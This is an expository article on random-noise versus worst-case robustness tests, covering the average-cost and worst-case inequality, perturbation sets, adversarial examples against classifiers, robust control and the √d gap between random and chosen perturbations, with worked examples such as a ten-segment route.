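# Random noise and worst-case perturbations as tests of robustness

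## What average and worst-case tests measure

A robustness test measures how much worse a decision-making system performs when something about its situation changes. The system can be anything that turns observations or parameters into actions that can be scored, such as a thermostat, a route planner, an image classifier or an AI agent. Engineers run these tests because the conditions a system meets in use are never exactly the ones it was designed for.

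Two kinds of test are common. In a random-noise test, the tester draws many changes from a probability distribution and averages the resulting drop in performance. In a worst-case test, the tester searches all changes up to a certain size for the one that reduces performance most. The two results can differ greatly for the same system, and which matters more depends largely on where the changes come from.

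### The terms

A system's policy is the fixed rule it uses to pick its actions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of attacks on agents that learn by trial and error, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define it as a mapping from states of the world to actions. The tests described here change only the system's circumstances. The system isn't retrained between trials, so its policy stays the same throughout.

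A perturbation, written δ, is one such change, and J(δ) is the policy's cost under it. J(0) is the cost without a perturbation. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for wireless engineers, gives the example of a radar, where the cost is the error in locating a target and the uncertain quantity is the radar's actual position.

The perturbation set, Δ, holds every perturbation that the test allows. Usually these are all the perturbations up to some radius ε:

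Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

The double bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure affects how large the set of allowed perturbations is. For example, a set that allows a one-minute delay on every stretch of a road is much larger than one that allows one minute of delay in total.

A random-noise test also needs a noise distribution P, which specifies how likely each perturbation is. These pieces are enough to define three quantities exactly.

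- The average cost is the expected cost when perturbations come from P: E[J(δ)], with δ drawn from P.
- The worst-case cost is the largest cost anywhere in the set: sup J(δ) over all δ in Δ. (The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no cost in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some perturbation reaches it.)
- The failure probability is the chance that the cost passes a stated limit c: P(J(δ) > c).

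The average cost and the failure probability are undefined without P, whereas the worst-case cost requires no probabilities. If all the noise falls inside Δ, the average cost cannot exceed the worst-case cost.

Testers rarely know any of the three exactly. They estimate the average from a finite sample of draws, and they search for the worst case. The found worst case may cause less error than the true one, which a better search of the same set might find. Against a neural network, the search usually uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. The simplest such attack that Schott and colleagues describe takes a single step in that direction.

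### Three places where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation can change what the system observes. For example, rain on a car's camera lens changes the picture of the road but not the road itself. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks (mostly in robotics and control), Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of error to sensor noise and time delays.

A perturbation can also change the parameters of the world in which the system acts. For example, a delivery robot that learned to brake on dry floors may meet a wet one, where friction is lower. Testers can treat the unknown friction coefficient as random or as worst-case. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes one line of work that draws masses and friction coefficients at random and trains for the best average performance, and another that uses gradients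 to search for the most harmful values. Both typically hold the chosen values fixed for a whole run, which makes the perturbation static. A time-varying perturbation may change at every step.

The third place is the system's own weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. To fit a model on a phone, a company stores each weight with fewer digits, which changes every weight slightly. Wang and colleagues list such rounding and quantization errors, along with hardware failures, among the ordinary sources of uncertainty in computation.

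Gu and colleagues classify perturbations differently. They do not perturb weights, and they put errors in carrying out an action, such as a motor that turns less far than commanded, in a separate category. Here, such errors count as changes in the world.

Both kinds of test can be used at each place. *HypEMBER* (2026) tests random noise by comparing five agents, all trained in noise-free simulations, after adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to their observations and to the physical parameters of the simulated system. Gu and colleagues' benchmark also offers random noise, but it lets any algorithm serve as the adversary, which chooses perturbations to worsen the agent's performance. In one version, the adversary is a large language model that receives a description of the task and the current state and reward, then outputs a false state for the agent to act on.

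### A route of ten segments

Suppose a planner picks a route of ten road segments and predicts a trip of 20 minutes. Each segment takes either one minute more or one minute less than predicted, with equal chance and independently of the others. Arriving after 25 minutes means a loss of 1,000, for example from a missed flight, and arriving by then means no loss. The perturbation δ is the list of ten deviations, and no segment deviates by more than one minute, so ε = 1.

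If k segments run late, the other 10 − k run early, and the trip takes

20 + k − (10 − k) = 10 + 2k minutes.

Seven late segments give 24 minutes, which is in time, but eight give 26, so failure requires at least eight late segments. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns, 45 have exactly eight late segments, 10 have nine and one has all ten. The failure probability is therefore 56/1,024, or about 5.5%, and the average cost is 1,000 × 56/1,024, or about 55.

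The worst case takes no probability to work out. All ten segments run late, the trip takes 30 minutes and the cost is 1,000.

Both numbers are correct. The average, 55, is the cost per trip over a long run of trips, although no single trip costs 55. The worst case, 1,000, is the most a single trip can cost. A firm that sends drivers down this route every day needs the average to set a budget. Someone who must know whether they will catch the flight however bad the traffic is needs the worst case.

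Hu (2026) argues in *Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines* that planning software should report both the estimated probability that a plan still works under a stated distribution and the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks it. For the route, the probability is 94.5%. If delays can take any value up to a minute, the smallest perturbation that breaks the plan is half a minute per segment. Ten 30-second delays bring the traveller in at 25 minutes, and a longer delay on every segment makes them miss the flight. The plan usually succeeds, but it can fail with delays well below the one-minute maximum.

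The average also depends on the whole noise distribution, including how the delays are correlated. Suppose all ten segments run late in rain and early in dry weather, and it rains on half the days. Each segment is still late half the time and deviates by one minute, but now half of all trips take 30 minutes and the average cost is 500. A tester who measured each segment separately and then sampled them as if they were independent would get each segment's figures right but underestimate the average cost by a factor of nine. The worst-case cost is 1,000 whether or not the delays are correlated.

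Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, use real data to show a related weakness in portfolios that rely heavily on an assumed distribution. They built portfolios from ten risky assets using 300 months of past returns. Some portfolios minimised the probability of a loss, assuming that future returns would follow the historical distribution. Others had to avoid a loss for every return in a chosen set. On the original data the probabilistic portfolios did best, though two of the three set-based methods came close. Bertsimas and colleagues then multiplied each return by a random factor between 0.98 and 1.02, and at least one set-based method beat the probabilistic portfolios in every comparison. This was a single random trial, which they call typical, and 2% is a sizeable error in a monthly return.

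### Risk depends on how the perturbations arise

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. An average loss combines the same two quantities. It can reasonably be treated as the risk when perturbations in use arise by the same process as the test noise and the mean is what people care about, but either condition may not hold.

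In the example with independent delays, suppose a person who wants the traveller to miss the flight can hold up some of the segments. If this person controls two segments, the traveller misses the flight when at least six of the other eight run late by chance. The probability of that is 37/256, so the failure probability rises from 5.5% to 14.5%. It rises to 50% with control of five segments and to 100% with control of eight. No delay is longer than before and the perturbation set is the same, but a test with independent noise would still give an average of 55 in every case.

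Selecting among predictions can favor large errors even when nobody intends harm. A planner that compares hundreds of routes and takes the one with the shortest forecast will tend to choose one whose forecast is too short, because an optimistic error helps a route rank first. The errors on the chosen route are then worse than those on a route picked at random.

Even good probabilities can become outdated when there is a real opponent. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast an earthquake or a tornado, which strikes at random, with an attacker who studies the options first. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against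 both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. On these figures, the attacker prefers B, so the defender should guard heavily against B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. The attacker has a 40% chance of learning that B would fail, and then turns to A. Guarding only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while guarding lightly against both saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but they did not account for the attacker's ability to learn more before choosing.

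Even without selection, the average can mislead when a rare loss matters more than its contribution to the mean. A 5.5% chance of losing 1,000 has the same average cost as a certain fee of 55. A firm with thousands of trips a year can treat the two as nearly equal, but a traveller who flies once, to an appointment that can't be rescheduled, cannot. In principle, setting J far above 1,000 when a missed flight is ruinous would fix this by raising the mean, but in practice somebody has to choose that number. A reader who sees only the mean still cannot tell a steady small cost from a rare disaster. This is one reason to report the failure probability as well, or a tail average, which is the mean cost over, say, the worst 1% of outcomes.

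The worst case alone does not measure risk. If nobody is blocking roads and the segments are independent, all ten run late on one trip in 1,024. A traveller who already allows 28 minutes and adds two more would benefit from the extra two about once in three years of daily driving. Adding them may make sense for a flight, but it would be odd to do so for a trip to buy milk.

### Where the two tests come from

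Both ideas are older than machine learning. Stochastic optimisation averages over a probability distribution for the unknowns; *Parallel Optimization* (2026) traces its first mathematical formulations to 1955 papers by Dantzig and Beale. Robust optimisation replaces the distribution with a set of possible values and looks for a decision that works for all of them. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the field took off in the late 1990s and drew much of its motivation from robust control, which designs controllers that must keep working when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Ease of computation also played a part. In their portfolio example, 600 set-based problems took a little under ten minutes to solve, while eight probabilistic ones took more than five hours.

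Research on adversarial examples applied worst-case testing to learned systems. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates this work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which searched for tiny changes that would make image classifiers fail. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, chosen distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% right.

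The gap persists in later classifiers. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) distinguishes whether an attack can find a harmful perturbation of a given size from whether a random perturbation of that size is likely to do harm, which testers often confuse. Random search found far fewer failures than the attacks did, even with 700,000 draws per image and an image counted as a failure if any one draw fooled the classifier. The two counts were close only when the allowed perturbations were large.

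## When a worst-case cost bounds the cost under noise

On the ten-segment route, the average cost stayed below the worst-case cost. A two-line proof shows that the average cannot exceed the worst case when the two tests match. One worst-case calculation then bounds the average cost for every noise distribution confined to the perturbation set, including distributions nobody has measured. If the tests don't match, the average can exceed the reported worst case, sometimes by a lot.

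### The inequality

Let W be the worst-case cost over the perturbation set, and suppose every noise draw lies in that set.

1. Every draw δ satisfies J(δ) ≤ W, because no cost in the set exceeds W.
2. Averaging both sides over the noise gives E[J(δ)] ≤ W, because W is a constant.

The mean cost under noise equals the worst-case cost W only if the noise produces that cost with probability one. W − J(δ) is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if it is zero on almost every draw. In the route example, at least eight segments would have to run late on every trip for the two costs to be equal.

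The proof doesn't require the noise to be independent or symmetric, or the cost to be smooth. It also shows that a tail average cannot exceed W, and that the failure probability is zero if W is no higher than the limit c. Wang and colleagues similarly define robustness by requiring the cost to stay within a tolerance for every value in an uncertainty set that contains all possible realisations.

The argument assumes that every draw lies in the set, that W is the true maximum over the set, that both tests use the same policy and cost, and that the adversary may change the perturbation at least as often as the noise does.

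### Noise outside the set

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 to each of 10,000 inputs, and separately searches all perturbations with a total length of up to 0.1. These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 0.01 is the size of the noise per input, while 0.1 limits the length of the whole perturbation. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 0.0001 each, so its mean is 1.0. Its standard deviation is about 0.014, so nearly every draw has a length within 2% of 1.0, which is about ten times the search's limit.

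Let the cost be the squared length. The average cost is then 1.0, while the worst-case cost at radius 0.1 is 0.01, a hundred times lower. The chance that a draw lands inside the search radius is less than 1 in 10⁷⁸⁰⁰, so in practice the two tests have no perturbations in common. A radius of 1.05 would take in all but about one draw in ten billion or fewer. The worst-case cost there is about 1.10, which is above the average again. (Engineers who train a neural network against noise of the wrong size make a related mistake.)

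No finite radius contains all Gaussian noise, however, so many theorems assume bounded noise. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins et al., 2019) studies a linear system whose disturbances never exceed a fixed size. The total cost of the paper's controller exceeds that of the best linear controller, chosen with hindsight, by at most an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the running time. The guarantee covers both random and adversarially chosen disturbances, but Gaussian noise will eventually exceed the size limit. Raising the limit weakens the guarantee, because the permitted excess cost grows with the square of the limit.

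There is a simple repair if the cost has a ceiling. Suppose a share p of draws falls outside the set, and the cost never exceeds M anywhere. Splitting the average into draws inside and outside gives

E[J(δ)] ≤ (1 − p)W + pM.

With W = 10, M = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the bound is 9.99 + 1, or about 11. With p = 0.01, it is 19.9. The ceiling matters as much as the share. If M is a million, even p = 0.001 gives a bound of about 1,010. For a cost with no ceiling, such as the squared length above, the repair gives no bound unless the tester can bound the average cost of the outside draws another way.

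### A guarantee for the wrong set

Chen, Aravena and Zhou argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) that a worst-case design can be more dangerous than one that openly accepts a small risk, because a worst-case designer puts all the effort into the assumed set and ignores what happens outside it.

Their example is a feedback system with two uncertain numbers: the rate at which a deviation grows by itself and the strength of the control. Both are Gaussian, with means of −10 and 20 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. The perturbation set is a box in which each number can differ from its mean by up to 17, and 91% of draws fall inside it. Controller A keeps the system stable everywhere in the box. Controller B fails in one corner, about 0.02% of the box's area, where growth is fast and control is weak. A therefore does better in a worst-case comparison, even though the system is unstable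 under A in 2.3% of all draws, 112 times as often as under B.

A fails whenever the growth rate reaches 10, however strong the control is. The box only includes growth rates up to 7, so these failures lie just outside it. B fails only when the growth rate reaches twice the control strength, which is much rarer. In a second example, the box covers 99% of draws, and A is about 22,000 times as likely as B to become unstable.

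The repaired bound is still correct here, but it ranks the controllers wrongly. If instability has a cost of 1 and stability a cost of 0, then W is 0 for A, so A's failure rate is at most 0.09, the share of draws outside the box. For B, W and the bound are both 1, even though B fails in about 0.02% of draws.

Chen and colleagues prove that for linear systems of this general type, any controller that works throughout a bounded set will fail for some parameter values outside it, so a bigger box would still leave some failures outside. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, return to the controllers from the second example and compute how large the box can grow before each one fails. The radius is 49.6 for A and 46.4 for B, so A looks more robust. Because designers rarely know how much probability a box of a given size covers, they recommend plotting how the share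 of parameter values that keep the system stable changes with the radius.

These comparisons assume the given Gaussian distributions and that the two numbers are independent. In the first example, the ranking stays the same even if growth is fastest exactly when control is weakest. B then fails in 0.6% of draws, and A still fails in 2.3%. Other distributions could reverse the ranking.

The inequality still holds, but the objection shows that the set is an assumption, and testers should check it against data too. Zhou and Zhu (2025) do this in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*. They take the set as given and count how many of n held-out outcomes fall outside it. If k do, they estimate the share outside as (k + 1)/(n + 1), which counts the next outcome as falling outside. If n is 999 and every outcome falls inside, the estimate is 0.001, the value of p used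 above.

That estimate is at least as large as the true share on average over repeated samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be too low. For 95% confidence with 999 outcomes, Zhou and Zhu's general margin adds about 0.046 to p, which raises the bound from 11 to about 56. This margin is larger than necessary when no outcome has fallen outside the set. The method also assumes that future outcomes come from the same process as past ones, an assumption an attacker can violate. A tester who picks the set after seeing the counts needs fresh data for the final estimate.

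A set can also be so large that W, though it still bounds the average, is too high to be useful. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. Small changes to the model's internal state can represent physically impossible outcomes, and a worst-case search that includes them makes safe actions look dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy choose the set's size using recorded data and exclude states unlike that data. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

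### A found maximum and a proved one

Even with the right set of perturbations, a search may miss the highest cost in the set, and the average cost under noise can then exceed the worst case the search found. In the route example, suppose a search starts from the predicted times, delays one segment at a time, and keeps a delay only if the cost rises. One late segment makes the trip 21 minutes long but leaves the cost at 0, so the search keeps no delays and returns a worst case of 0, while the average cost under independent noise is 55.

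Gradient searches against neural networks can fail in much the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that looked robust only because attackers could not get a usable gradient. The gradient was missing or wrong, varied at random between runs, or became extremely small or large in a very deep computation. New attacks that worked around these problems broke six defences completely and one partially.

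The inequality implies that if even one random draw from inside the set has a higher cost than the worst case found, the search fell short. Finding no such draw does not prove that the search succeeded. For four defences examined in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), random sampling found no failures that a standard gradient attack had missed, yet the attack still overestimated their robustness. Testers often look for five warning signs of unusable gradients, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which a defence shows none of them and is still unsound.

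For some costs, a proof can replace the search. A cost is convex if its value at a weighted average of two perturbations is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. Suppose the perturbation set is a box, with separate limits on each component. Every point in the box is a weighted average of the corners, so if the cost is convex, its value at that point is at most the same weighted average of the corner costs, which can't exceed the highest corner cost.

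Checking every corner gives W exactly, but a box with 10 components has 1,024 corners and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Finding W for large problems therefore requires the cost to have more structure. If the cost is linear, for example, the worst corner sets each component to whichever limit raises the cost. A neural network's error is usually not convex in its input, so its maximum may not be at a corner.

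Convexity also puts a floor under the average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex cost is at least the cost at the average perturbation. For noise with mean zero, this gives

J(0) ≤ E[J(δ)] ≤ W.

Suppose the traveller loses 1 for every minute after the 25th, instead of a flat 1,000. This convex cost is 0 for the predicted trip, about 0.08 on average under independent noise, and 5 in the worst case.

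If the cost isn't convex, noise can lower its average. Suppose the loss is again a flat 1,000 and the predicted trip takes 26 minutes. The traveller always misses the flight without noise, but with noise they catch it whenever fewer than five segments run late, and the average cost falls to 623.

Proofs of an exact maximum are rare when the system learns as it goes, but Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, gives one. The state of Ho's system is a single number x, which starts at zero and follows

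xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

The controller chooses u, and the disturbance w can take any value from −1 to 1 at each step. The multiplier a is constant but unknown, and lies between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is a number here, not the perturbation set. The cost is the peak, the largest size that x reaches. Ho proves that the lowest worst-case peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

No controller does better, because an adversary can first use the disturbance to push the state to a size of at least 1. This reveals nothing about a, because a has only multiplied zero so far. The adversary can then set a to Δ or −Δ, whichever pushes the state in the same direction as the controller's next move, and add a disturbance in that direction too. The state then reaches a size of at least 1 + Δ.

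Ho's controller achieves this value. It tracks the interval of values of a that still fit the observations, and acts as if a were the midpoint. If the current state is x and the interval has length L, the next state's size is at most 1 + L|x|/2. The next observation confines a to a window of width 2/|x|, so it is more informative when the state is large. Ho shows that L|x| therefore never exceeds 2Δ, so the peak never exceeds 1 + Δ.

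Ho also tested the controller numerically for values of Δ from 0.25 to 500, using random disturbances, disturbances aligned to do the most harm, and repeated searches from random starting points. None produced a peak above 1 + Δ, and the sequence from the proof reached it to machine precision. These runs alone would show only that the worst case is at least as high as the highest peak found. The proof establishes 1 + Δ as an upper bound, so it also bounds the average peak under any noise that respects the limits and leaves *a* unchanged. Rounding errors near x = 0 can make a simulated peak appear to exceed the bound.

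### The same policy and the same cost

Suppose the traveller could take a train that always arrives on time and costs 40 more than driving. The worst-case cost of the train is 40, and the average cost of driving is 55. A report that gave only these two figures would seem to contradict the inequality, but the figures are for different policies, and the inequality relates the worst-case and average costs of the same policy.

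A team that designs one policy for average conditions and another for bad ones can easily mistake the second policy's worst-case cost for a bound on the first's. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares two such controllers on ten randomly generated problems. One minimises the expected cost under an assumed noise distribution, and the other minimises the highest expected cost over a range of distributions around it. The robust controller had a much lower worst-case cost, especially when the range was wide, but that lower cost isn't a bound for a team that deploys the other controller.

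The two tests must also measure the same cost. With Δ = 5, the state's peak size under Ho's controller never exceeds 6. If a = 1 and the only disturbance is 1/6 at the start, the state stays at 1/6 forever, because it is too small for the controller to learn anything about a. The sum of the state's sizes over time then passes 6 after 36 steps and keeps growing. The reverse can also happen. Ho constructs a controller that makes rare but ever larger test moves. The number of steps on which its state is too large grows only with the logarithm of time, but the state's peak size has no limit.

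### Perturbations that change during a run

The bound of 1 + Δ also requires a to stay constant. If an adversary can change a at every step, it can always choose the sign that pushes the state further out, and for Δ ≥ 1 the worst-case peak is infinite.

Random changes are enough to break the bound. Let Δ = 5, and draw a afresh at each step, uniformly between −5 and 5. The controller can't know the next value, and the variance of a is 25/3, so the mean squared state grows at least eightfold per step whatever the controller does. If the disturbances are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the mean squared state is above 78 by the third step. A peak of 6 would keep it at or below 36. Every value of a was allowed in the worst-case calculation, but changing a during the run was not. (Switching can even destabilise a system that is stable under each of two settings held fixed.)

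When testers don't know how often the real perturbation will change, they can let the adversary change it during the run. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the error rates of a policy's observations can drift before performance drops by more than a chosen amount. They consider one adversary that picks a single set of error rates for the whole run and another that can vary the rates based on everything that has happened so far. Any drift that is tolerable against the second adversary is also tolerable against the first, because the second could also keep the same rates throughout.

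In one example, a rover must decide whether to cross a sandy corridor or take a longer, safer route. It can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular, and it checks grain size before texture. Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, which would trap it. If the rover reads the size correctly, misreading the texture as smooth sends it into the sand. If it misreads the size as small, also misreading the texture sends it safely around. An adversary with one fixed rate of texture errors therefore hurts the rover in the first case and helps it in the second. The freer adversary can limit texture errors to the first case.

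The freer adversary's worst case is also easier to compute. The time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while for the fixed adversary it can grow exponentially. But if the real error rates stay fixed, the freer adversary gives a more pessimistic answer than the fixed one.

### A low average does not bound the worst case

The inequality has no converse. Suppose the cost is a million in a region that the noise hits once in a million draws, and zero elsewhere. The average is 1. If the region shrinks until the noise hits it once in a billion draws, and the cost there rises to a billion, the average is still 1 but the worst case is a thousand times higher. The worst case can grow without limit in this way while the average stays at 1, so no formula that uses only the average can bound W.

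If the cost is never negative, its average limits how often large costs occur. For example, if the average is 55, at most 5.5% of draws can have a cost of 1,000 or more. But the average doesn't limit how large the rare costs are.

To get a bound on W from the average, a tester must know something about the cost function itself. Wang and colleagues include one such property in their definition of robustness: a perturbation of size ε may change the cost by at most l·ε, for some constant l. Suppose this limit applies between any two points in a ball of radius ε. Some point in the ball costs no more than the average, and no other point is more than 2ε away from it, so

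W ≤ E[J(δ)] + 2lε.

With an average of 1, l = 3 and ε = 0.5, the worst case is at most 4. But l has to hold everywhere in the ball, including places the noise almost never reaches, so random draws alone can't establish it.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a related result for problems with many successive decisions. Worst-case changes to the problem lower the best long-run average reward by at most σH₀, where σ is the size of the changes and H₀ is a constant that depends on the problem. This bound also comes from the problem's structure, not from a test with noise.

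Where such knowledge is only approximate, the failure rate under noise may have to be extremely low before a tester can infer much about the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) calculates how low for image classifiers, assuming that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.6 per pixel, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest misclassified image to be more than 5.0 away from the original. Confirming that rate by sampling would take more than a quadrillion draws.

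## Why random noise rarely finds the costly direction

The average cost can be low while the worst case is high if the cost jumps in one tiny region. In systems with many inputs, the same gap appears without any jump. The cost can rise steadily in one direction and still barely change under most random perturbations, because a random perturbation spreads its length over every available direction and so moves very little along that one.

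### A cost with a constant slope

Close to the unperturbed input, a smooth cost is nearly linear:

J(δ) = J(0) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient, a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the cost rises with each input. The product g·δ multiplies each input's change by its rate and adds the results.

An adversary with a perturbation of length ε increases the loss most by pointing it along g, which adds ε‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same length is equally likely to point in any direction.

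1. Turn the axes so that the first one points along g. Lengths stay the same, and all directions remain equally likely. The added cost is then ε‖g‖u₁, where u₁ is the first component of a random vector u of length 1.
2. u₁ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the added cost averages zero.
3. The squares of the d components of u sum to 1, and all the components behave alike, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of u₁ is therefore 1/√d.

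A random perturbation adds zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖g‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The worst-case perturbation adds √d times this standard deviation, which is 10 times with 100 inputs and 1,000 times with a million.

Random noise has a smaller effect than chosen changes because random changes partly cancel. On the ten-segment route, choosing a one-minute delay on every segment makes the trip ten minutes longer. If each segment is instead randomly a minute early or late, the total is typically off by √10, or about 3.2 minutes. With a million equally important inputs, chosen changes of one unit each add up to a million, while random changes of the same size typically add up to about 1,000 in either direction.

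The average change in cost under random noise is zero however steep the cost is, so it cannot distinguish a system from one whose gradient is a hundred times as long. But the spread of these changes grows with the gradient. A tester can multiply the spread by √d to get the worst-case increase without finding the direction that causes it, but only if the cost stays linear all the way out to the worst case.

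### How rare a bad direction is

Call a direction's alignment t if it has a share t of the worst possible effect. For a random direction in d dimensions,

P(alignment ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2).

With d = 10,000 and t = 0.5, this is exp(−1,250), or about 10⁻⁵⁴³, so random draws will practically never find a direction with even half the worst-case effect.

A short geometric argument gives the bound for t up to about 0.7. In a ball of radius 1, the points whose direction has alignment t or more form a cone with a rounded end. This cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centred a distance t along g. A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the cone fills at most a fraction (1 − t²)^(d/2) of the original ball, which is never more than exp(−dt²/2).

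For t = 0.5, the smaller ball's radius is 0.866, and 0.866 to the power 10,000 is about 2 × 10⁻⁶²⁵. *Smoothed Analysis of Moore-Penrose Inversion* (2010) gives a lower bound on the chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁶²⁷, counting directions that lower the cost by the same amount. The exponential formula is easier to use, but it therefore greatly overestimates the chance here.

Drawing more samples helps very little. With 10,000 inputs, a typical draw has 1% of the worst-case effect. There is about a 99.9% chance that the largest effect in a million draws is less than 6% of the worst case, and about the same chance that the largest in a billion is less than 7%. A gradient attack avoids this problem by computing g and moving along it. For a neural network, computing g takes about as much work as a few ordinary runs.

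*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result for linear regression. As the number of inputs grows, the extra error from perturbations vanishes if the test may ignore a fixed share of them, however small, but the extra error in the worst case does not.

### A cost that curves

Suppose the cost has no slope at the unperturbed input, but curves upward:

J(δ) = J(0) + λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … + λ_dδ_d²

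Any purely quadratic cost function can be written in this form by rotating the axes. The λs are its eigenvalues, and each gives the curvature along one axis.

The adversary puts the whole perturbation along the steepest axis, which produces an increase of ε²λ_max. Under random noise, each δᵢ² averages ε²/d, so the average increase is ε² times the mean eigenvalue. The ratio of the worst-case increase to the average increase is therefore the largest eigenvalue divided by the mean eigenvalue.

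Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, and one eigenvalue is 100 while the other 9,999 are 0.01. The eigenvalues sum to 199.99, so their mean is about 0.02. With ε = 1, the worst case adds 100, about 5,000 times the 0.02 that random noise adds on average. Fewer than one random draw in 10²¹ adds even 1, a hundredth of the worst case.

The steep axis accounts for half of the average effect of random noise. But a second system, with all 10,000 eigenvalues equal to 0.02, has almost exactly the same average, and its worst case is also 0.02. A tester who records only the mean would miss the difference between the two systems, which appears in the spread. In the second system, every perturbation of length 1 has the same effect, whereas in the first the effect varies by about 0.014 from draw to draw.

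Most real cost functions have both slope and curvature. Under random noise, the slope adds nothing to the average cost, which reflects only the curvature, even when the slope accounts for most of the worst-case cost.

### When the gap closes

With one input there are only two directions, and a random draw of length ε takes the worse one half the time. With two inputs, the typical effect is 71% of the worst. The quadratic gap disappears when all the eigenvalues are equal, because every direction then has the same effect.

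Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose measuring robustness by adding Gaussian noise to a network's inputs many times and reporting the error that the network stays below in 95% of trials. Two of their data sets, on cancer deaths and flu vaccination, have a single input, so random noise tests everything that a perturbation of that size can do. Their breast cancer data have 30 inputs and their images of handwritten digits have 784. For a linear cost, a worst-case perturbation would have 5.5 times the typical random effect on the breast cancer data and 28 times on the digits. The measure therefore understates the worst case much more for the digits than for the cancer deaths.

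The gap between random noise and the worst case also depends on how the test measures the size of a perturbation. Suppose a test limits each input separately, and only one input affects a linear loss. If the noise is uniform between the limits, one draw in 20 comes within 10% of the worst case, no matter how many irrelevant inputs there are. Under such limits, the gap is large only when many inputs each affect the loss a little.

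### The √d theorem for classifiers

A perturbation usually harms a classifier's output only if it changes the label, so researchers often ask how large a perturbation must be to do that. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) answered this for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the inputs and chooses one of two labels by the sum's sign, so the boundary between the labels is flat.

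The theorem relates the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label to the greatest length at which random perturbations change it in at most a stated share of draws. If that share is 1%, the random length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the shortest length, where d is the number of input dimensions. When d is 2,500, the lower limit on this ratio is about 15, and a sharper version of the upper limit is about 34. A direct calculation with the normal distribution gives a ratio of 21.

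The paper's running example uses square images that contain one line, either vertical or horizontal. Images with a vertical line are slightly brighter. In a 50-by-50 image, the offset is 0.002 per pixel, while the line has a brightness of about 1. The most robust linear classifier that classifies every image correctly adds up the pixels and ignores the line. Darkening every pixel by a little over 0.002 makes it misclassify a vertical line as horizontal. Random noise must be at least about 0.03 per pixel to change the label in more than 1% of draws.

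The worst case is so close because of the feature the linear classifier uses. In a four-pixel version, Fawzi and colleagues compare this classifier with a quadratic one that detects the line's orientation. Both classify every unperturbed image correctly, but with an offset of 0.05 per pixel, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to fool the linear classifier, while no perturbation shorter than 0.71 fools the quadratic one.

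Neural networks have curved boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the theorem to boundaries that curve gently enough. It also added a case between random noise and worst-case perturbations, in which the adversary can use any combination of m randomly picked directions. On average, these directions capture a share m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the adversary needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation is only 10 times as long, but the proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat, with a radius of curvature at least about 500 times the distance to it.

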